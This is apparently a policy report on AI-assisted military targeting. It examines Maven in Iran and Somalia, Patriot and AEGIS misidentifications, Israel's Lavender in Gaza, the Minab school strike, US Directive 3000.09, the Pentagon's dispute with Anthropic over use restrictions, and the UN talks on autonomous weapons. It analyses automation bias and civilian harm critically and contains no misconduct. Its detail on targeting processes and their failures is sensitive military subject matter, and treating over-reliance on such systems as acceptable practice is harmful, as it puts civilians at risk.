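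Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. Russian crews used them in early 2025 to attack the main supply road to the Ukrainian forces in Kursk. The fibre limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag on trees. It protects the link between drone and pilot, but the pilot still can't see a target inside a cellar.

Decoys have worked against expensive weapons. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told reporters that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had sent the copies' positions to ships in the Black Sea, so the fast, accurate link between sensor and weapon made Russia waste its missiles sooner. Russia also sends cheap foam and plywood drones along with its real attack drones. Microphones pick up both, and defenders who fire at every drone they hear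 use up ammunition on drones without warheads.

Crews that attack with camera-equipped drones are harder to fool, because the pilot can look more closely during the approach. Armies have therefore relied more on cover and dispersal. Artillery crews keep guns apart under trees and netting, headquarters move into basements, and engineers hang nets over long stretches of road. These measures also make guns harder to supply and tanks harder to mass for an attack.

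Both sides in Ukraine also attack each other's reconnaissance. Since 2024 Ukraine has used small, fast drones to ram Russian reconnaissance aircraft, which cost far more. Rubikon, a Russian drone organisation formed that year, hunts Ukrainian drone crews and their supply vehicles. Machine-speed networks in Ukraine depend on people who launch aircraft and change batteries within reach of the enemy, whereas Central Command could run much of its war in Iran from Florida.

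### Inferring causes from a war

Unlike an exercise, a war can show what is possible under fire. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in a day, and drones have made roads far behind Ukraine's front dangerous. It is much harder to show what caused either result, because there is no version of either war without the software to compare against.

Several accounts of the war in Iran infer AI's role from the pace of targeting. Airwars writes that the rate of new targets suggests AI was supplying the target banks. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the pace a feat seemingly enabled by AI. Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, thinks that Maven's central role "can be assumed", after the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. They may all be right, but their agreement adds little evidence, because each infers the software's effect from the pace it is supposed to explain.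 RUSI also says that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

Cooper said processes that used to take hours or days now took seconds. Vision of Humanity mentions an Army goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour and writes that Cooper seemingly confirmed the military had reached it, but handling one message quickly doesn't imply that rate for a whole headquarters. That goal would amount to 24,000 decisions a day, while US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day.

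Video from Ukraine has a different bias. Units and manufacturers publish hits, and companies advertise equipment as battle-tested, but few release footage of every flight. Fifty videos of successful attacks could come from 60 sorties or from 500. Viewers also never see the vehicles that no drone found, so the footage makes targets look easier to find than they are.

Partial comparisons can help. The difference between Iran and Yemen suggests that Maven alone does not produce a high strike rate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at early US use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after the AI was introduced. But Washington also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, so a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of AI from that of the looser rules. In Ukraine, researchers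 could compare movements and losses on foggy and clear days along the same stretch of front. Fog grounds armed drones and also blinds cameras, so this would measure the combined effect of surveillance and strikes.

The Pentagon could do better with its own records. For each target in Iran, it presumably knows whether software or a person first proposed it, how long staff reviewed it, which weapon they chose and what later assessment found. Comparing similar targets proposed by software and by people would show whether the software was right as often and whether shorter reviews let through more mistakes. The comparison would also require someone to check the results, and Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody will.

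## Reported errors and civilian harm

Inquiries, survivors and monitoring groups have checked some results of machine-assisted targeting, nearly always because somebody had died. In each case it helps to separate what the sensors and software reported from what people then did, because a wrong report needs a different remedy from a wrong response to a correct report.

### Two air-defence systems

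The US Navy's AEGIS system and the US Army's Patriot system both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help crews classify each contact as friendly, unknown or hostile, and can fire without further approval if the crew selects that mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare how the services used them. The Navy relied more on people, and several qualified sailors helped identify each contact. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a crew has very little time to react to a ballistic missile.

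On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's AEGIS system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, and the captain fired. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the American ship USS Stark a year earlier.

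Investigators could establish what AEGIS had reported because the ship's computers recorded it. It is less certain why the crew got it wrong. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected the system's output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. According to the 2024 comparison, however, the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Greater confidence in the machine would help a sailor who reads the altitude correctly but disbelieves it, but not one who misreads it and needs a better display. A misreading under stress is quite plausible because AEGIS showed altitude as a number, so sailors had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

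During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified both aircraft as missiles. In some of that war's Patriot accidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person gave the required confirmation for the engagement, an example of automation bias.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found human and technical failures. It criticised the system's displays, software and operating procedures as badly suited to the mission. Training had consisted largely of rote drills, and crews had heard that Patriot succeeded in the 1991 Gulf War, a claim analysts have since disputed. According to Kahn and colleagues, crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

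The low base rate of missiles made the problem worse. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 2003, and Iraq fired only a small number of ballistic missiles. Even a system that very rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile would have many chances to do so.

Both services' policies failed at least once, but this does not show that they are equally dangerous. Comparing them would require knowing how many contacts each system handled and how many correct decisions its crews made.

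### A vehicle near Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American sensors were watching the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle and killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, survived but lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the US broadcaster NPR that the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home.

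If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and engineers measuring Maven's precision would count that as a success. The mistake came when people concluded that the vehicle was a threat. Whether it was a threat depended on who was inside and what they intended, which a box drawn around the vehicle cannot show.

Maven's detection may still have contributed to the deaths by drawing attention to the vehicle, but a helicopter crew might have spotted it a minute later anyway. Soldiers on a night raid also had reason to fear an unidentified vehicle, however they learned of it.

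Barakat's injuries and his friends' deaths are better documented than Maven's role, which became public only when Manson's book came out more than six years later. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, compared its records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports Airwars's figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

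| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Of the 54 additional civilian deaths, about 35 came from the larger number of strikes and about 19 from more deaths per strike. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The change in the table's last row, from roughly 9 strikes in 64 to 31 in 153, is weak evidence that the underlying risk rose, because a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in four if the risk had stayed the same.

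Maven might have contributed to the rise in strikes, since finding more targets is one of its purposes. However, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017. Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors also took on more of the work. Even without new software, these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the danger of each one.

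The rules changed some eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. Researchers could partly separate the causes by dividing the strikes into three groups: strict rules without Maven, loose rules without Maven, and loose rules with Maven. A jump in civilian deaths per strike between the last two groups would be better evidence against Maven than the published comparison. However, the middle group would be small, and commanders may have taken several months to make full use of the looser rules.

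Researchers would also need to know which strikes used Maven, which the Pentagon rarely discloses, and to settle on a count of the dead. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing the Guardian, reports that US Africa Command has confirmed only six civilian deaths from its operations in Somalia, while Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians.

Little is known about how well the software worked in Somalia. Manson reports that Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that put Maven below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither figure is specific to Somalia, and the models may have done better there because developers first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration,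 described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than wars that attracted more attention. By her account, errors there posed less danger to US operations but no less to Somali civilians.

When asked about the findings, Palantir said its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures cannot support that claim either, because the looser rules would also hide any benefit.

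### Lavender's nominations in Gaza

After October 2023, Israel used two systems to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) nominated mainly buildings, and Lavender rated how likely individuals were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, the magazine +972 published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew that about 10 percent of its nominations were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, mainly checking that the target was a man.

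At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Spending longer on each name would not have helped much if officers had still only confirmed that the target was male, because that check catches women the software flagged by mistake but passes every man it flagged by mistake.

The Israeli armed forces denied that they used AI to identify terrorists. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. That requirement does not show how carefully officers followed it, and the practices the anonymous officers described may not have been typical.

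In a footnote to the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues call the reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, published in 2024, they instead attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. The footnote relies on one article, so it cannot settle the dispute, and Israel has published no record of how long reviews took.

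If this explanation is right, the main decision was where to set the threshold, and commanders made it before anyone looked at a name. If Lavender's scores are accurate and commanders accept everyone rated 80 percent or higher, up to one in five of those accepted will be wrongly identified. With a threshold of 70 percent, it could be three in ten. An officer who approves these nominations may be following orders rather than deferring to the machine, so training against automation bias would do little. Both explanations can be true, because a lower threshold produces a longer list, which leaves less time to check each name.

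GZERO Media relays a similar account of quick approval from Manson, in which an American artillery targeter found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson describes a process so fast that the ability to check what lies behind that decision is "quietly eroding". The account identifies no wrong target or victim, so it is evidence of how one person came to review nominations but not of harm. It shows that initial scepticism may not last, although a long run of good nominations could have changed the targeter's mind just as easily as pressure to work quickly.

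### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Other counts reach nearly 200. President Trump first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

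The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, so sensors had recorded the change years before the strike.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report, says that at least one analyst also noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official database from which the US develops targets. Other analysts reviewed the same building several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entries, and its more automated replacement is years behind schedule.

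Staff entered the site into Maven under its old label, alongside other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Maven also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. In March, the geographer Craig Jones said that nobody could yet rule out that AI had mistaken the school for a military target, according to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*. The later accounts instead trace the mistake to the database, and don't describe computer-vision software misidentifying the school as a naval facility.

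But officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike also think reliance on AI played a part. They told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

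Both statements can be true, because software can work as specified while its users count on a check that it does not perform. Users then take the absence of a warning as evidence that the data are sound. This is the same kind of omission error as trusting a detector that sends no alerts in darkness.

Klare reports that in March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". The September account does not overturn this. On present evidence, AI did not create the error, but trust in AI may have made staff less likely to catch it. Without Maven, staff would have started with the same wrong label. They might have taken longer and looked at a newer picture, but several people had already reviewed the building in peacetime, with no rush, and left the label unchanged.

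Other safeguards had also weakened. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were optional but had become routine, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about this target. Commanders can also order a check of the intelligence behind each target. Central Command vetted targets before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the school remained on the list.

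The officials also blame the White House's demand for an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets. Haste explains only part of the failure, because the site had been in the database for years. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each of 1,000 first-day targets with a recent satellite image, the work would take 500 hours, or just over three working days for a team of twenty. Some targeting experts hope that software will eventually make such comparisons, for example by checking targets against public maps and sending anomalies to a person.

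Physical evidence, satellite images and several investigations indicate that American missiles hit a school that US records still described as military. The evidence about Maven is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. Other outlets' reports, such as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, repeat Bloomberg's findings without independently confirming them. The officials may also have reasons to stress one cause over another, since blaming software, a database or staff cuts shifts responsibility away from whoever approved the strike.

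Admiral Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead the inquiry, which made it more independent. The general submitted the findings in April, and Central Command was still reviewing them in June. In October, senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

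A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that US forces had not taken every practicable step to confirm the building's military use, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike, and another the same day in Lamerd that killed 22 people, were war crimes. Its report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

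### Errors people make without AI

People also misidentify targets without software like Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The New York Times found further cases in a Pentagon archive. In November 2015, American forces in Ramadi, Iraq, struck a building after they saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which was in fact a child, into a fighting position there. In early 2017, a US aircraft hit a car in Mosul that forces believed was a bomb. The strike killed a couple and their two children in the car, along with three other civilians. The Iraq cases and the medical facility strike happened before Maven began.

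These cases show that removing the software would not eliminate mistakes, but they don't show whether people make more mistakes with it or without it. Finding that out would require knowing how many strikes were made each way and searching equally thoroughly for victims after all of them. The known cases are not a fair sample, because reporters will probably hear about a missile that hits a school but may not hear about one that hits a remote farmhouse and leaves no survivors.

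Errors that software prevents are even harder to count. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Catching each anomaly might have prevented a wrongful strike or only corrected a minor error.

Wrongful strikes can also increase when the error rate falls. Suppose a staff without the software strikes 20 targets a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong, which is one mistake every two and a half days. With the software it strikes 300 a day and gets 1 percent wrong, or three mistakes a day. The error rate has halved, but the number of mistakes per day has risen more than sevenfold. The software has halved the total harm if the slower staff would eventually have struck all the same targets, but has probably increased it if that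 staff would have stopped after the first few hundred.

The error rate could have been higher than one in a thousand, even though only one school is known to have been among the more than 1,000 first-day targets. If 1 percent of the records were out of date, about ten targets would have been wrong, and the other nine might have been empty sheds that nobody had reason to report.

The well-investigated case of the Minab school shows where to look for more errors, because its outdated label was probably not the only one. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some of the target data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old. Starting in 2017, the intelligence agencies took more than a year to update critical information on targets in North Korea, where several thousand records were out of date.

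## Rules on human judgment in machine-assisted intelligence and targeting

Most written rules on military AI concern weapons that choose their own targets. Few of these rules apply to Maven, which staff used to prepare the strike on the school in Minab, because it does not fire anything and a person formally approves each strike. The law of war covers every attack, however the attacker found the target, but governments wrote it for staffs that could prepare far fewer targets in a day.

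### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to decide, while a planner choosing a building to bomb may have weeks.

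The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An example is a drone that searches a wood and dives on any launcher it finds. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile sent to destroy a launcher that an analyst has confirmed, engages only targets that an operator has selected.

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended, that it has been tested against realistic enemy countermeasures, and that operators can understand it and switch it off. Before fielding, someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. These checks would address several of the problems that detection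 software has had in fog, in jungle and against decoys.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. The automatic modes of AEGIS and Patriot appear to fit this second exemption, although Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and training. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

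The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the current version came out. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

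The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a department official as saying that there has always been one under the directive. It sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that fire without further human input. A commander could exercise the "appropriate" judgment hours before such weapons fire, when deciding where to release them.

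### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as the drone that filmed the launcher at the edge of the wood, and systems that are not weapon systems, which probably includes Maven. Maven's status is uncertain because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people needed to operate them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* would keep the directive's structure and tighten its definitions.

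Bringing Maven under the directive might change less than critics of the program hope. A weapon system that points out and ranks potential targets still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator controls the decision to select them. An officer who clicks "accept" every few seconds formally has that control. Developers would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and clear displays, but the senior review would not apply. The directive also sets no minimum time for looking at a target.

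Other Pentagon guidance does cover intelligence software. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance data. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from four of the ten projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

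Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, the true share of projects whose officials did not know about monitoring could be between about 7 and 65 percent. The staffing figures are more certain. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of those posts. The tenets are only guidance, so a project can ignore them without breaking a binding instruction.

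### New orders in 2026

In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would become an "AI-first" force. He also told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, which would prevent suppliers from setting narrower limits.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review of it every year in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

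The memorandum also orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which include intelligence networks. That policy could affect analysts more than any change to the weapons directive. Trump asked for systems that are reliable and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct the system. A staff that never checks whether its approved targets were real would struggle to meet the requirement to monitor outcomes.

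A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive does not mention. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements on the Pentagon. The 2024 defence authorisation act requires notice of changes to the directive, and the 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command that tests the weapons it uses may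 find faults sooner, but it also has a reason to approve weapons it wants to field. The Pentagon plans to set up a similar command by October 2027, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for it in the 2027 act as doubtful.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic was already supplying Claude for Maven when the Pentagon asked it to allow all lawful uses of the model. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that AI could assemble detailed profiles of people from data the government can lawfully obtain.

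The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command already govern how its personnel use a tool, and that a company should not be able to block a lawful operation. It also worried that if a model refused a request during an operation, the staff relying on it might have no substitute ready.

After talks broke down, Hegseth announced in late February that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The department has since been removing Claude from its systems, and contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their work for it.

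Two courts have reached different results because the government used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 procurement law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more.

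The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law more narrowly and concluded that it does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Disclosure matters because a headquarters that knows about a restriction in advance can buy another model for that task, while a hidden restriction might stop its work without warning. But the majority was partly concerned about future changes, which a disclosure made today cannot rule out.

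Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported it, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before completing the required review and that the ruling would discourage companies from building safeguards. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

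### What a supplier's terms can control

A supplier can forbid a use in its contract, train its model to refuse certain requests, or stop supplying updates. A contract term works only if the supplier learns about a breach, which is difficult on a classified network. A trained refusal doesn't depend on the supplier finding out, but the model has only the information the user gives it. If an officer asks for a ranking of 50 vehicles, the request doesn't show whether analysts will spend an hour on each one or approve them all within a minute.

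Anthropic's two exceptions would not have changed how headquarters ordinarily use Maven, because a person approves the strikes. They also would not have corrected the outdated label on the school in Minab. A supplier could write stricter terms, such as a minimum review time for each target, but it would have trouble checking compliance, and the Pentagon could turn to a competitor with looser terms.

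NSPM-11 weakens suppliers' control further. No company must be able to disable a system that US forces depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The rule on modifications protects users from a supplier that secretly adds restrictions. But if the supplier's engineers discovered that a model was mistaking buses for launchers, they would need the government's approval before making a major correction, and they could not switch the model off in the meantime.

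An "any lawful use" clause returns the question to the law, so its effect depends on how much the law requires.

### Verification and human control

The law of war sets three main rules for attackers. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target. All three apply to a strike that software recommended, and the people who plan and order it remain responsible.

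Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For a system that nominates members of an armed group as targets, as Lavender did in Gaza, lawyers and commanders must decide which roles make someone a lawful target. The software must then sort people into those roles correctly, and finally someone must confirm that the person in a particular house is the one on the list. Checking only the last point would not reveal that the software had listed a civilian.

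How much verification is feasible depends on the circumstances. If a launcher is about to fire, a commander may have no time for another sensor pass. But if software saves an hour in preparing a strike on a fixed building, spending ten minutes on a new satellite picture is feasible. Lack of time is a weak excuse for skipping that check if the staff used the whole hour to prepare more targets.

Some lawyers think software will also change how staffs understand the rules. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI makes the relatively vague parts of targeting law more mechanical and objective. Deciding whether civilian harm is "excessive" takes judgment, for example, but software needs a number. A commander could use an estimate of ten civilian deaths to think more carefully about a strike, or could approve every strike below a limit of ten without thinking.

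Many governments and campaigners call for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. No treaty defines it, but most versions require a person to understand a system well enough to foresee its effects, to limit where, when and against what it operates, and to be able to intervene. The United States prefers the word "judgment" because a commander can judge carefully whether to release an autonomous weapon over an empty stretch of sea but have no control over each shot. With decision-support software, the problem is usually that the officer has complete control over the strike, because nothing happens without a click, but may exercise very little judgment.

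Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* now calls on states to stop using AI-driven target recommendations until new international rules exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more permissive, holding that such systems should support human decisions and not replace them. The ICRC's position lets armed forces use software that improves verification, but it relies on them to recognise when the software has begun to replace human decisions.

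### British, NATO, Israeli and Chinese positions

Britain has the broadest published policy of the four. Its defence ministry's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, though "context-appropriate" is no more precise than "appropriate". A more detailed 2024 directive, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, including intelligence software that the American directive leaves out.

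NATO adopted six AI principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles cover more than weapons, and NATO leaves member states to apply them. It asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the same words the Pentagon uses in its own AI principles.

Israel has published much less about its procedures. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* (2026), legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review suggested targets in a "Target Room", and only a military commander can decide to use force. The article acknowledges the objection that fast target generation may allow too little human judgment to satisfy the duty of precautions, but responds that standing procedures require several steps to confirm that a target is military and to limit civilian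 harm. Those steps would answer the objection if officers followed them carefully, but the officers who described 20-second reviews disputed that this happened.

China told the UN talks in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would affect few real systems. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must be lethal, act without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations, so a weapon with a working off switch would fall outside the definition. China has published no detailed counterpart to US Directive 3000.09, so outsiders know little about how its forces review targets.

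### The UN talks and the Political Declaration

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

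The parties compromised on a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026), although the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto.

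Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to a headquarters like Central Command's in the Iran war. The Congressional Research Service notes that states still have no agreed definition of such weapons, but the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Such a treaty would probably not cover software that leaves final approval to a person.

The UN is discussing military AI in general in a separate series of talks, which included informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for the exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch warned that armed forces were adopting AI faster than they could test it. These discussions could take up decision support, but they are at a much earlier stage than the weapons talks.

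The United States launched the Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general and is one of the few international texts to mention automation bias. States that endorse it agree to train people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This commitment is not legally binding, and the declaration includes no test of whether the training worked. The study of West Point cadets could not establish whether training worked either.

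### When every strike is lawful

Yahli Shereshevsky, who co-wrote the experiments on Israeli officers, thinks faster targeting can do harm even if every officer follows the law. He explains why in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), using an argument he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. The law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target, and armed forces often hold back for moral, practical or operational reasons. Software that produces targets much faster could erode this restraint. Shereshevsky and Shany had already looked beyond legal compliance in *Programmed to Obey* (2025), their case against autonomous weapons.

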